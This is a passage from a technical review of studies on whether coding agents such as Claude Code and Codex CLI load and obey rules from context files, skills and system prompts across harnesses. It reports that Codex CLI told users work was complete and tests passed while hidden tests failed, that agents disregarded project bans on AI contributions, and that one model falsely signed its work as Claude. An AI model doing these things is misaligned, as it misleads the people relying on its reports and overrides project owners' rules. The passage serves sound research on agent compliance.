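A file can also load incompletely or at the wrong time. When Claude has a context window of 200,000 tokens, it receives only the first 40,000 characters of a file that loads on demand, plus a note to read the rest. If the header that lists a file's paths has a syntax error, the file loads in every session. If a user's personal rule file contradicts the project's, neither overrides the other, and Claude may follow either.

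Skills add more steps between the rule and the model. Each skill's description takes up about 100 tokens, according to Destefanis. Reference documents in the skill's folder enter the input only if the model opens the skill's body, the body points to them, and the task needs them. The model therefore sees a logger rule in one of those documents only if it makes two decisions that aren't about logging, first to open the body and then to open the document.

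### Text that the agent has to open

Giampieri compared several ways of delivering the same four conventions to Claude Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code. The test project was a small Python repository. One convention was to add a line to the changelog, and another was to read the current time only through the project's clock module. CONTRIBUTING.md stated all four. An attempt passed only if the code worked and followed the convention.

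Without further help, the agent opened CONTRIBUTING.md in 0.5% of attempts. The table shows the share of attempts that passed in one run of the experiment and how many characters of project instructions the model received on every turn.

| How the conventions reached the agent | Attempts passed | Characters on every turn |
|---|---|---|
| Only in CONTRIBUTING.md | 20.8% | 559 |
| CONTRIBUTING.md appended to CLAUDE.md | 76.4% | 2,519 |
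| Three rule files and a skill, all with paths | 87.5% | 559 |
| The same rule files and skill without paths | 75.0% | 1,688 |
| A hand-written set that included two skills without paths | 48.6% | 728 |

The first two rows use the same guide. Moving it from a file that the agent could open into one that always loads raised the pass rate by 55.6 points. Giampieri measured the rows in separate batches, but two measurements of an identical setup differed by only 4.2 points on these tasks, far too little to explain the gain. The files with paths beat the appended guide by 11.1 points, but this lead is less certain, with a 95% interval from 0 to 22.5.

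The third and fourth rows also share their text. Without paths, every attempt at the tasks for the three rule files passed. The whole loss came from the skill, which held a checklist for writing exporters. Attempts at exporter tasks passed 70% of the time when the skill had a path. When it had none, the agent never opened it, even though its description appeared on every turn, and no attempt passed.

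The hand-written set failed the same way. Its advice on the changelog and the clock was in skills without paths, and the agent never opened either skill in 90 attempts. A path apparently helps because the description then appears just as the agent starts working on the relevant files.

Across all the tests of new skills, the agent opened skills with paths in 28 of the 66 attempts that listed them, and skills without paths in none of 198. The second figure makes skills look worse than they are, because Giampieri deliberately filled 160 of those 198 listings with advice irrelevant to the project, which an agent had good reason to ignore. The checklist is better evidence because its advice was needed.

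These results come from one small model and one harness, and agents differ in how readily they open skills. The conventions also made less difference for a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5, which passed 88.9% of attempts without any rule files or skills. That left little room for a better loading tier to improve its results.

### Policies in open-source projects

Agents also rarely open policy files in real repositories. In *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules*, Yang, He and Zhou gave four agents 106 issues from 49 open-source projects that have rules for AI contributions. Depending on the project, the agent had to disclose that an AI wrote the change, run certain checks, leave a step to a human or refuse to contribute.

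In 347 runs, the rule was in a file that the harness doesn't load automatically. The agents opened that file in 12 of those runs (3.5%). They broke the rule in 248 runs, and in 242 of those they had never opened the file.

The team then tried two additions to AGENTS.md, which does load automatically. One was a sentence saying contributions must comply with the project's AI policy, and the other was the exact text of the rule. The table shows how often each agent made a truthful disclosure, with about 30 runs per cell.

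| Agent | Rule left in the project's own files | Reminder that a policy exists | Rule quoted in AGENTS.md |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37% | 37% | 77% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 40% | 60% | 76% |
| Codex, GPT-5.3-Codex | 17% | 31% | 60% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 23% | 14% | 20% |

For three of the four agents, quoting the rule roughly doubled or tripled disclosure. A reminder had less effect, and it had none on Claude Sonnet 4.6. A line such as "follow the policy in CONTRIBUTING.md" is therefore a poor substitute for quoting the rule. DeepSeek's disclosures didn't improve, partly because some were false, such as when it signed its work as Claude in some runs.

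Quoting other rules barely changed compliance. GPT-5.3-Codex ran the required checks in 4% of runs without the quotation and 8% with it, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 stayed at 42%. According to the paper's introduction, reminders and quotations raise this rate to between 90% and 100%, but its results show such rates only after a message that named the broken rule and asked for a fix. When the project banned AI contributions, three agents never refused, even with the ban quoted. GPT-5.5 refused in 3 of 30 runs.

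Loading a rule was thus enough to change the agent's behavior when the rule required a line of text in the contribution, but not when it required the agent to abandon the task the user had just given it. The agent may have disobeyed partly because it gave more authority to the user's request to fix the issue, which conflicted directly with the rule against fixing it.

### When agents know where the rules are

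Agents might open more policy files if told where to look. Dang, Goh and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* with 823 rules from the developer documentation of 12 Python projects. Four models worked on 500 tasks in two harnesses, mini-SWE-agent and OpenHands. A program checked every rule that applied to a run, including rules about the agent's actions during the run, such as running the tests before committing.

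In one setting, the prompt gave the web addresses of the documentation and told the agent to consult it before starting. Agents tried to fetch a page in only 28.9% of runs and obtained any text in 12.6%. Many attempts failed for technical reasons, such as a limit on the length of a command's output or a character-decoding error.

In the other setting, the team put the rules in a local file and told the agent to read it. Agents opened the file in 91.6% of runs. Average compliance per rule check rose from 55.7% to 64.4% in mini-SWE-agent and from 58.2% to 67.0% in OpenHands.

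The average gain of about 8.75 points understates the effect of reading the rules, because the share of runs in which the text reached the model differed by only 79 points between the two settings (12.6% and 91.6%). If reading has the same effect in both settings, it raised compliance by about 8.75 / 0.79, or 11 points. Kimi K2.5 gained more where it opened the local file more often. It gained 1.0 point in mini-SWE-agent, where it opened the file in 42.6% of runs, and 5.2 points in OpenHands, where it opened the file in 91.4%.

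Many of the rules also describe what models do anyway. Compliance with rules on language and framework style was already 84.0% in mini-SWE-agent without the local file and rose only to 85.1% with it. Compliance with commit conventions, which vary from project to project, rose from 59.9% to 87.0%. For example, Django requires an issue number in the commit message while Flask prohibits one, so no single default behavior would comply with both.

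To make the local file, Dang and colleagues split long documentation pages into single requirements of about 12 words each, so the wording and length changed along with the location. Even with this file, agents broke about a third of the applicable rules.

### The missing comparison with the user's message

The closest available experiments, by Giampieri, by Yang, He and Zhou, and by Dang and colleagues, don't show whether the logger rule would work as well in AGENTS.md as in a programmer's request. They compare text that the agent has to find with text that loads automatically or that the agent is told to read. Tsuchida and colleagues say that Yang, He and Zhou provided the rule "in the prompt", but the rule was in AGENTS.md and never in the user's request.

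There is some reason to expect only a small difference between putting a rule in a project file and putting it in the request. Claude Code and Codex CLI deliver the context file in a user message, so a rule in the file has the same role as a rule in the request. In the conflict experiment by Huang and colleagues, project files and user messages tied. But the file's text comes earlier in the input, among other project instructions, while a rule in the request is right beside the task. No published experiment seems to have put the same sentence in each place and counted violations.

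### Length, position and number of files

Programmers have to decide how long to make a file that loads in every session and where to put each rule. McMillan tested these choices in the largest controlled experiment on context files so far, with 1,650 Claude Code sessions and 16,050 functions. The test rule required the agent to begin the body of every new or modified function with the comment `// @tracked`, and the stated reason was an internal audit system.

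The main comparisons used Claude Sonnet 4.6 on one TypeScript project, with 50 sessions for each version of the file. The p-values come from a statistical model that allows for differences between sessions and between tasks. A low p-value would be evidence of an effect.

| What varied | Functions with the comment | p-value | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| File length: 25, 100, 250 or 500 lines | 60.0%, 65.2%, 67.7%, 64.0% | 0.16 | 0.096 |
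| Position in a 250-line file: line 2, 63, 128, 187 or 250 | 67.7%, 63.2%, 64.0%, 64.0%, 61.8% | 0.83 | no support |
| Files: CLAUDE.md alone, with AGENTS.md, or with AGENTS.md and two more CLAUDE.md files in subfolders | 67.7%, 68.2%, 61.7% | 0.19 | no support |
| Contradicting instruction in AGENTS.md: absent or present | 63.7%, 64.1% | 0.76 | 0.053 |

None of the p-values is low, but that alone doesn't show that a choice has no effect, since a small experiment can miss a real one. A Bayes factor can provide evidence of no effect, because it compares how well the data fit an effect with how well they fit none. The Bayes factor of 0.096 for file length favors no effect by about 10 to 1, and the factor of 0.053 for the contradiction favors no effect by about 19 to 1. With other starting assumptions, these odds ranged between roughly 5 to 1 and 50 to 1.

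The Bayes factor for length measures the evidence for a steady rise or fall in compliance as the file grows. It is less informative about uneven patterns, such as the dip at 25 lines. Still, these results give a programmer no reason to cut a 500-line file to 100 lines to improve compliance with one important rule.

This is compatible with Eliav's finding that obedience collapses as rules accumulate. McMillan lengthened files by adding ordinary project material around one rule and scored only that rule, whereas Eliav required a short essay to satisfy every rule on the list. Lengthening a file may barely reduce obedience to its most explicit rule, even if the model ignores many of the others.

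McMillan did not detect an effect from the rule's position or the number of files. McMillan says the design rules out effects above about 6 points, but the results allow for larger ones. Compliance was 5.9 points lower with the rule on the last line than near the top, with a margin of error of 5.9 points, so the true difference could be anywhere from zero to almost 12 points. The same is true of the 6-point drop with two extra files in subfolders. Putting the most important rule near the top has no downside and might help.

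The test of several files also kept the rule in the main CLAUDE.md and moved only the surrounding material into other files, so the result doesn't show that a rule works as well in a file that loads on demand.

The contradicting instruction told the agent not to put comments inside function bodies, except for documentation. It was a general style rule, while the rule for the marker named an exact comment and gave a reason, so agents may have treated the marker as a justified exception. Two equally specific instructions, such as "use the logger" and "use print", might interfere with each other more.

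McMillan didn't vary the sentence itself, and with a similar marker, changes of wording moved compliance far more than any of these features did.

### The task and the length of the session

The agent's task mattered more than any change McMillan made to the files. These are the rates for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on each of the five tasks, across all versions of the file.

| Task | Average functions per session | Functions with the comment |
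|---|---|---|
| Add a reusable button | 1.2 | 84.4% |
| Add a status endpoint | 1.0 | 82.6% |
| Add user login | 16.0 | 72.7% |
| Build an analytics dashboard | 15.0 | 71.3% |
| Restructure an existing sidebar | 17.5 | 45.1% |

The sidebar was the only task that mainly involved changing existing code. An agent editing a function may be less likely to add a comment that the original lacked, but one task can't establish this. The sidebar and the dashboard also differ in subject, number of files and kinds of function.

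Absolute rates also varied with the project and model. With the same file, Claude Sonnet 4.6 used the comment in 67.7% of functions on the main project and 56.7% on a larger TypeScript project. Claude Opus 4.6, the more capable model, reached only 54.9% on the main project. Opus 4.7 reached 82.0%, but it ran in a newer version of Claude Code with a different reasoning setting, and it returned a question instead of code in a quarter of its sessions.

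Compliance also tended to fall as a session went on, and the odds of compliance were about 5.6% lower for each additional function. These odds are the chance that the model obeys the rule divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a 75% compliance rate means odds of 3 to 1. After ten more functions, those odds would be 3 × 0.944^10, or about 1.7 to 1, which is a compliance rate of 63%.

McMillan hadn't planned to test for this pattern, so it needs an independent check. It also varied by task and file type. The odds of compliance fell by about 17% per function in the dashboard task and 4.5% in the sidebar task, but showed no steady decline in the login task. In the dashboard task, compliance in component files fell from 98% among the first three functions to 14% from the sixteenth on, while compliance in page and layout files stayed high throughout. Part of the apparent decline may therefore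 come from the order in which agents write different kinds of code.

Agents still followed the rule some of the time after first breaking it. In sessions with at least one omission, the first typically came at the fourth function, and 55% of the functions after it still had the comment. Nearly two thirds of all functions complied, but 65.7% of sessions had at least one omission, so only about a third of sessions would satisfy a team that needs the rule to hold everywhere.

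Each of McMillan's sessions had a single request. In longer conversations, the harness may summarize earlier text or load the file again, and either could change the pattern.

### When the file disagrees with the code

A context file can load correctly and still contain outdated instructions if no one updates it when the code changes. Xu and Wu, in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, cite a survey of 441 company repositories in which 73.8% of such files had never changed after the first commit.

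The experiment used 40 small Python projects built for it, in which the project file specified one convention and the existing code consistently used another. In some, the file specified print and every module used the logger. In others the conflict was reversed, so a model's own preference couldn't decide the overall result. The agent had to add a feature that required choosing between the two conventions four or five times. The agents were Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 5.5, and Codex CLI, running GPT-6 Sol.

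In half of the 320 runs, the user's personal instruction file had an extra sentence telling the agent to follow the existing code whenever code and documentation disagree, and to report each inconsistency.

| | Without the sentence | With the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Choices that followed the code, both agents | 4.2% | 91.4% |
| Choices that followed the code, Claude Code | 7.5% | 94.4% |
| Choices that followed the code, Codex CLI | 0.8% | 88.3% |
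| Runs that passed the tests, both agents | 89.4% | 100% |

Without the sentence, 90.1% of choices followed the file, and the rest matched the code or matched neither. Claude Code mentioned the conflict in 79 of its 80 runs and usually followed the file anyway. Codex CLI rewrote existing code to match the file in 20 of its 80 runs, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those 20.

Xu and Wu explain this by the rank of the messages. The file reaches the model in a user message, while the code arrives in the result of a tool call, which ranks lower. From this they correctly predicted that agents would follow the file even after noticing the conflict, and that a sentence giving the code precedence would reverse the outcome.

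A simpler explanation makes the same predictions. "Use print() for progress messages" is an instruction, whereas a module that calls the logger only shows what earlier programmers did. A model with no concept of rank would still have only one explicit instruction to obey. The formal definition in *IH-Challenge* leads to the same conclusion, because rank matters there only when two instructions can't both be satisfied. The extra sentence gives the model a second explicit instruction about exactly this situation, and the model doesn't need to rank tool results to obey that one either.

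The experiment can't separate the two explanations because the file always arrived as a user message and the code always as a tool result. A better test would put "use print" in a README that the agent has to open, so that the instruction also arrives as a tool result. If rank is responsible, agents should follow the code much more often. If they prefer explicit instructions to examples, they should mostly keep using print.

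One result suggests that rank alone can't explain whether an agent follows the file. Claude Code followed it in fewer than half of its choices about how to represent money and how to handle configuration, although those instructions arrived in the same message as the others. Their content made a difference, perhaps because of the risk of a wrong calculation. Claude Code also introduces the file with a note that the file's instructions override default behavior. The study rules out that note as the explanation for compliance, since Codex CLI adds no such note and followed the file even more often.

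The extra sentence isn't safe for every project. Xu and Wu treated the file as the outdated source in all 40 projects, but a team often writes a rule to change what the code does. If a team adds "use the logger, not print" to a project full of print calls, the file is right and the code is out of date. An agent with the extra sentence would probably keep using print. The team could instead state in the file that the rule replaces an older practice.

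### Instructions in real commits

Controlled experiments test a few rules that the researchers picked. In *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, Voria and colleagues tried to measure whether agents obey the instructions that programmers actually write. They compared 621 versions of context files with 6,541 commits that agents made while those versions were in force.

A language model extracted 14,902 possible instructions from the files. Of these, 6,552 were explicit, told the agent to do something specific and could be checked in the resulting files. The last condition excluded instructions such as "run the linter", which leave no trace in a commit. Another model then wrote a checking script for each instruction. The team accepted scripts for 4,123 instructions, and 2,053 of those applied to at least one commit.

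On average, agents followed an instruction in 59.8% of the commits it applied to, but the median was 100%. They always followed 54.4% of the instructions, never followed 37.3%, and sometimes followed the other 8.3%, so few instructions had a rate near the mean.

Small samples exaggerate the split. The median instruction applied to only three commits, and 26.3% of instructions applied to just one, so their compliance rate could only be 0% or 100%. But when Voria and colleagues kept only instructions that applied to at least five commits, 86.2% were still at one extreme or the other.

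The scripts are a bigger problem. One of the researchers inspected 94 and judged that 67, or 71.3%, correctly checked their instruction. The most common fault was to treat an example as a requirement. If the instruction is to name tests after the module, "such as test_orders.py", a faulty script might look for a file with exactly that name and count every commit without one as a violation.

Other scripts were too lenient. 62.3% of the accepted scripts marked a commit as compliant even when it was unrelated to the instruction. The team filtered out commits that changed no relevant type of file, but any unrelated commit that passed the filter would usually still count as compliant.

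Scripts that are too strict lower the average and scripts that are too lenient raise it, so the true mean could be higher or lower than 59.8%. These errors don't cancel out in the split between instructions always followed and never followed, because a script that is too strict tends to return 0% every time and one that is too lenient tends to return 100%. If 28.7% of the scripts are wrong and all of those are too strict, they could account for about three quarters of the instructions that agents apparently never followed. The real share is surely smaller, but we can't tell from the study how much smaller.

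The scripts also examined whole files before and after a commit, not just the lines the agent changed. If a file already contained print calls and the agent added a function that used the logger, a script for the logger rule could still report a violation. Checking only the changed lines would avoid this. A team that wants to know whether agents follow its context file could write such a check for each rule that matters.

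## The same rules under a different agent harness

A team whose programmers use both Claude Code and Codex CLI needs the logger rule to work in both. They can copy the sentence into each harness's context file, but the two harnesses put different text around it and usually run different models.

### From the file to the model

The table compares how the two harnesses handle a rule. The details about context files come from *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, and those about skills and system prompts come from *Skill Roulette* (Lee, Lulla and colleagues, 2026).

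| | Claude Code | Codex CLI |
|---|---|---|
| Project's context file | CLAUDE.md | AGENTS.md |
| Programmer's personal file | `~/.claude/CLAUDE.md` | `~/.codex/AGENTS.md` |
| Message that carries both files | User message | User message |
| Text that introduces them | A statement that the instructions override default behavior | A heading with the project's path, then an INSTRUCTIONS tag |
| Adding a rule to the system prompt | A command-line option appends it | The programmer has to replace the built-in instructions |
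| Folder for a project's skills | `.claude/skills/` | `.agents/skills/` |
| How the model opens a skill | It calls a special skill tool | It reads the file like any other |

A harness might not load a rules file with the wrong name. Dhuri gave four harnesses the same rules by saving identical copies as AGENTS.md, CLAUDE.md, GEMINI.md and QWEN.md.

Both harnesses put the programmer's personal file and the project's file in one message, with the personal file first. Two colleagues on the same project can therefore give the model different text next to the logger rule. One colleague's personal file may even contradict the rule by stating a preference for `print`, so a rule that works on one machine could fail on another, even with the same harness and model.

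The text that introduces the files differs much more. Claude Code also tells the model to follow the instructions exactly as written, while Codex CLI does not. Both use a user message, so the authority view predicts no difference. The wording view allows for one, since "exactly as written" could encourage a literal reading. No published experiment seems to have tested both introductions on the same model. The study of outdated files used a different model in each harness.

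A rule in the system prompt is harder to move to another harness. To add one sentence in Codex CLI, Lee and colleagues have to copy the built-in instructions from the harness's first request, append the sentence and supply the whole text as a replacement. They repeat this for each model and version.

Harnesses also differ in how much text of their own they send to the model. Lee and colleagues sent the request "Reply with OK" from an empty project and counted the tokens in the first call to the model. Nearly all the tokens came from the harness's system prompt and tool definitions. OpenCode and Pi, the other two harnesses in the table, are open-source and work with models from many companies.

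| Harness | Tokens with Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Tokens with GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 19,434 | 19,953 |
| Codex CLI | 15,556 | 14,429 |
| OpenCode | 7,443 | 4,200 |
| Pi | 2,300 | 1,160 |

A 278-word rules file, the length of Dhuri's, is roughly 370 tokens. With GPT-6.1 Sol, it would make up about 2% of the first input in Claude Code and about 24% in Pi. Longer context files did no detectable harm in McMillan's experiment, but a harness's text contains many instructions that can compete with a rule.

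In all four harnesses, the model decides whether to open a skill. In Claude Code and OpenCode, it opens one by calling the skill tool. In Codex CLI and Pi, it reads the skill's file with an ordinary file or shell command, and it may read only part of the file. A logger rule near the end of a long skill could therefore be missing from the model's input even though the log records that the model opened the file. A script that searches for calls to a skill tool would also miss every skill opened in Codex CLI.

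### Shared formats, different software

Harnesses increasingly accept the same files. *Harness Engineering* found that nine of the eleven harnesses it covered supported skills in the same SKILL.md format by July 2026. Codex CLI had copied Claude Code's names for hooks and could import Claude Code's sessions and settings, and OpenHands could read Claude Code's plugins. A team can therefore move many files between harnesses without rewriting them.

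The software that uses those files still differs greatly. Mini-SWE-agent is about 100 lines long, gives the model a single tool for running shell commands, and keeps the entire history in the input. Claude Code has 43 tools. Gemini CLI condenses earlier context, and Codex CLI maintains notes that carry over between sessions. A rule that the agent read early in a long session might remain in the input word for word in one harness but only as part of a summary in another.

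Some rules also depend on a particular harness. A system prompt might include the rule that the agent "must use TodoWrite", a tool for keeping a task list. In a harness with no tool of that name, the agent can't obey the rule, however clearly the programmer writes it.

The same study found that harness makers were moving policies on agents' behavior out of the prompt and into configuration. If the harness itself applies a setting, such as a ban on a certain command, the result doesn't depend on how the model reads it, so this trend isn't evidence that models obey YAML better than prose.

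### One file, two readings

In Dhuri's experiment, agents responded differently to the same rules file. They added features to small web applications in three steps, and hidden tests checked the finished code. With the file, Codex CLI's pass rate fell by about 31 points, while the pass rates of Claude Code, Gemini CLI and OpenCode barely changed.

The drop came from a conflict between the rule on idempotency keys, which identify repeated requests, and the rule to do only what the task required. Under the first rule in the file, any handler that can be retried "requires and checks a caller-supplied idempotency key", with webhooks and payment calls given as examples. The file also required the agent to choose the strictest reading of an ambiguous requirement without inventing scope.

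Codex CLI required the key on routes where the task hadn't mentioned one. The hidden tests never sent a key, so they failed. Its score fell in six of 12 projects, and in all six the added requirement appears in its own messages. When Dhuri gave it a file of similar length without any checkable rules, it passed every hidden test, so the content of the rules caused the drop, not the presence of a context file.

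Codex CLI also wrote tests for its own version of the requirement, and they passed. In 11 of its 36 steps, it reported that the task was complete and all tests passed, but the code failed more than half of the hidden tests. A programmer who relied on that report wouldn't have noticed the disagreement.

Codex CLI's reading was defensible, since the file called for the strictest interpretation. Dhuri had written the hidden tests to fit a different reading and hadn't planned the conflict. The experiment measures the harm from a badly specified rule better than compliance.

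The size of that loss is uncertain too. Each agent attempted each project only once with the file. The 11 misleading reports came from only four projects, because a key added in the first step stayed in the code for the next two. The 95% interval for Codex CLI's loss runs from about 11 to 53 points.

The result can't show whether the harness or the model was responsible, because Codex CLI ran GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Code ran Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini CLI mainly ran Gemini 3.8 Flash, and OpenCode ran a DeepSeek model. GPT-6.1 Sol might have added the keys in any harness.

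### When model and harness change together

Most comparisons between harnesses have this problem. The compliance rate of one model in one harness can be written as a sum:

```
rate = overall average
     + effect of the model
     + effect of the harness
     + effect of this particular pairing
```

Suppose a Claude model in Claude Code obeys the logger rule 80% of the time, and a GPT model in Codex CLI obeys it 60% of the time. The 20-point gap could come entirely from the models or entirely from the harnesses. The GPT model could also be 10 points better and Codex CLI 30 points worse. Running the GPT model in Claude Code would help separate the two effects. If it scored 60% there too, changing the harness would make no difference for that model, though it might still make one for Claude.

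In *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, Khatri (2026) tested the same AGENTS.md files with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code and GPT-5.5 in Codex CLI. Each agent worked on real changes to three Python projects under three conditions: with no file, with the full text always present, or with a set of reference files that it could open. Khatri added the full text to the system prompt in Claude Code but to the start of the user's message in Codex CLI, so the placement differed along with the model and harness.

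| Condition | Claude Code, runs that passed the tests | Codex CLI, runs that passed the tests |
|---|---|---|
| No context file | 24 of 45 | 30 of 51 |
| Full text always present | 25 of 45 | 29 of 51 |
| Reference files to open | 25 of 45 | 27 of 51 |

The model and harness are the same within each column, and neither column shows a measurable effect on correctness. A difference between the columns is weak evidence about the harnesses.

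These tests measured whether the code worked, not whether the agent obeyed the file. One project's file included a warning that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the full suite 3.67 times per session without that file and 2.44 times with it. The agent may have heeded the warning, but the comparison covers only a few tasks and the difference could be chance.

Khatri also found that a fair set of tasks is hard to choose. On six of the 15 tasks that both agents attempted, one agent passed some runs and failed others, while the other always passed or always failed. Changing the second agent's instructions could hardly show an effect on those tasks. The same problem arises with a rule that one of the agents would follow anyway.

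*LH-Bench* (Gupta and Chandwani, 2026) compared Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI on turning visual designs into working web pages. All three received the same expert-written skill, but each ran only models from its own vendor. A judge model scored the pages from 1 to 5.

| Harness | Models and scores |
|---|---|
| Codex CLI | GPT-5.2 Pro 4.27, GPT-5.2 3.94 |
| Claude Code | Opus 4.6 4.19, Opus 4.5 3.88, Sonnet 4.5 3.66 |
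| Gemini CLI | Gemini 3.1 Pro 3.73, Gemini 3 Pro 3.59 |

Changing only the model in Claude Code moved the score by as much as 0.53 points. The best scores of the three harnesses differed by 0.54 points. Differences between models could therefore explain the whole gap between harnesses, though the data can't show that they do.

Claude Code and Gemini CLI also had hooks that checked each page preview and returned a diagnosis. Codex CLI scored highest without such hooks, but it might have scored higher with them, so its result doesn't show that hooks are useless. Codex CLI has since adopted Claude Code's hook vocabulary, so the comparison is out of date on this point.

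### A benchmark with three harnesses

*OctoCodingBench* (MiniMax, 2026) directly measures whether models obey rules. A judge model scores 2,422 pass-or-fail checks across 72 tasks. The rules come from seven sources, including system prompts, context files, skills, tool descriptions and saved memories.

The best model on its leaderboard, Claude 4.5 Opus, passed 91.2% of the checks but obeyed every rule in only 36.2% of tasks. If failures were independent, a model with that pass rate and an average of 33.6 checks per task would obey every rule in about 4.5% of tasks. The actual share is about eight times as high, so failures probably cluster in some tasks, or the number of checks varies widely. The two measures also rank models differently. DeepSeek V3.2 passed more checks than MiniMax's own M2.1 (90.4% against 89.2%), but both obeyed every rule in about 26% of tasks.

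The benchmark supports three harnesses, but each task belongs to only one: 54 to Claude Code, 11 to a coding extension called Kilo and seven to Droid, a commercial agent. A lower score in Droid could mean that its seven tasks were harder. The result of a single task would also change Droid's share of flawless results by 14 percentage points.

The leaderboard is more useful for comparing models, because the harness is fixed for each task and every model faces the same mix of harnesses. It can't show how well a set of rules would carry over from Claude Code to Droid, because that would require running the same tasks in both.

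Dang and colleagues ran the same four models on the same tasks in mini-SWE-agent and OpenHands. With the rules in a local file, average compliance was similar in both harnesses, but Kimi K2.5 opened the file more than twice as often in OpenHands. The harness had a large effect on whether this model saw the rules, but averaging over the four models mostly hides it.

### Skill Roulette

Lee and colleagues designed *Skill Roulette* to cross models and harnesses more fully. They plan to run Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol in each of Claude Code, Codex CLI, OpenCode and Pi, for 20,400 trials in all. The study is a registered report, which sets out the hypotheses and analysis before data collection, so it has no invocation rates yet. It contains only the design and a small pilot that measured costs.

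In each trial, an agent gets one task on a small web server and a choice of skills. In the basic version, one of four skills matches the task. For example, if the task is to read a request's headers, the matching skill is the one described as handling HTTP request headers. The researchers record whether the agent opens that skill.

Before the main trials, Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 has to open the right skill in 60 out of 60 attempts for each of four tasks. If its true rate on a task were 95%, it would pass that task less than 5% of the time. If it misses once, the researchers look for a problem and revise the task or the skill. This makes later failures easier to interpret, but it also tunes the tasks and skills to one model in one harness, which could give that pair an advantage over the other seven.

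Other trials change the skill's description, the number of competing skills and the wording of the request. The part most relevant to placement puts the same discouraging sentence, which tells the agent not to use skills if it can manage without them, in five places:

- a comment in the code
- a project document such as CONTRIBUTING.md
- the context file
- the user's request
- the system prompt

This would provide the missing comparison between a sentence in a context file and the same sentence in a request, at least for an instruction about using skills.

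The design separates the effect of the model from the effect of the harness better than the earlier studies do. Each model keeps the same reasoning setting in all four harnesses, and three of them connect to it directly. The fourth, the other vendor's harness, must connect through OpenRouter, which translates between the two companies' interfaces. If Sonnet 5.5 opens fewer skills in Codex CLI than in Claude Code, the translation could be part of the reason. Comparing OpenCode with Pi avoids this problem for both models.

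Even if results differed clearly between two harnesses, the cause would be unknown, because the system prompt, the tools and the way skills are presented all change together. Lee and colleagues will report the rates for all eight pairs of model and harness, but their planned significance tests compare conditions only within each pair, so they won't formally test the harness's effect.

Most conditions have only 10 trials per task and pair. The difference between two such conditions has to be at least 40 percentage points to be significant, so the study could easily miss an effect of 20 points. The basic version has 60 trials per task and pair, which gives a more precise estimate, though for only four tasks.

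The outcome measured is whether the agent opened a skill, not whether it obeyed the contents. Failing to open skills is still a serious problem if a specification is spread over several of them. According to Lee and colleagues, if a job needs four skills and the agent opens each one 60% of the time, it opens all four only about 13% of the time.

### When a harness splits the work

Harnesses also differ in how many agents work on a task. Aider uses a single agent, Claude Code can start subagents that start further subagents, and Pi leaves subagents to extensions. Moving a specification from one harness to another can therefore change how many times information passes between agents before an agent applies a rule to it.

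In *Governance at the Boundary*, Li and Wang (2026) tested the effect on 100 variants of five bank cases. The agent had to check a customer's identity and follow anti-money-laundering rules. In some cases, the right action depended on a small fact, such as whether a holding company owned 26% of the customer, which required the agent to act, or 24%, which did not.

They compared three arrangements with the same tools and policy. In the first, one agent handled the whole case. In the second, three agents worked in sequence, each passing only a summary to the next. In the third, a coordinator assigned work to subagents and saw only their reports. A program checked whether the summaries and reports kept the decisive facts the agents had found. The table shows how many of these facts were lost in cases that required two handoffs in the second and third arrangements.

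| Model | One agent | Three agents in sequence | Coordinator and subagents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0 of 16 | 9 of 16 | 22 of 26 |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 0 of 27 | 1 of 30 | 1 of 18 |

A single agent has no handoffs, so its handoff losses are zero by definition. The other losses depended heavily on the model. With Qwen, the coordinator's subagents found 26 facts, but only four reached the coordinator, while the single agent found 16 and had them all available when it decided. With gpt-4.1-mini, nearly all the facts were kept in the handoffs.

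Every agent could read the full policy, but the agent making the decision sometimes lacked the information needed to tell that a rule applied. Copying a specification to every subagent wouldn't solve this problem.

A missing fact could make the decision too lenient or too strict. In one case, the agent had to investigate a hidden owner, but the summary left out the owner, so there was no investigation. In another, a customer shared a name with a politician but had a different date of birth and nationality. When the report omitted those differences, the coordinator raised a needless alarm.

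The evidence is limited because the counts are small and both models are old. The program looked for particular strings, so it may have counted some paraphrased facts as lost. The agents also handled only eight of 596 cases correctly from start to finish, too few to show how much the lost facts reduced overall compliance.

The logger rule could fail in the same way. A subagent might find that another program reads the output of a module's print calls, but leave this out of its report. The main agent, with the rule in its input, would then replace the print calls with logger calls and break the other program.

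## Writing a specification that survives translation between harnesses

A team can't rewrite the prompts, tools and models of every harness its programmers use, but it can choose how to word its rules, where to store them and how to check the results. The table lists six practices for a specification used in several harnesses. "Tested" means an experiment varied this factor and measured whether models obeyed. "Inferred" means the practice follows from related results, and "untested" means no published experiment seems to have tried it.

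| Practice | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the list of rules short | Tested on essays, inferred for code | Models obey a smaller share of the rules as the list grows |
| Write each rule as a direct command | Tested | Three of four pairs of harness and model obeyed it more often than a conditional |
| State in the text which instruction prevails in a conflict | Tested | It raises compliance but doesn't guarantee it |
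| Put essential rules in a file that always loads | Tested | Agents seldom open policy files that they have to find |
| Leave out tools and paths that only one harness has | Inferred | An agent can't call a tool that its harness lacks |
| Keep descriptions of the code apart from commands | Untested | Agents follow outdated files, but nobody has compared mixed files with separated ones |

Most of these tests ran in a single harness. The advice on loading has the best support across harnesses, because it held in both harnesses Dang and colleagues tested.

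Separating descriptions from commands takes care because many sentences could be either. "Migrations run in order of file name" might be a fact about the code or an instruction about naming. In *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, people who checked a model's sorting of such statements agreed with it 82% to 83% of the time. A heading such as "About this project (may be out of date)" would at least make clear that the team means the text under it as description.

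### Settling conflicts in the text

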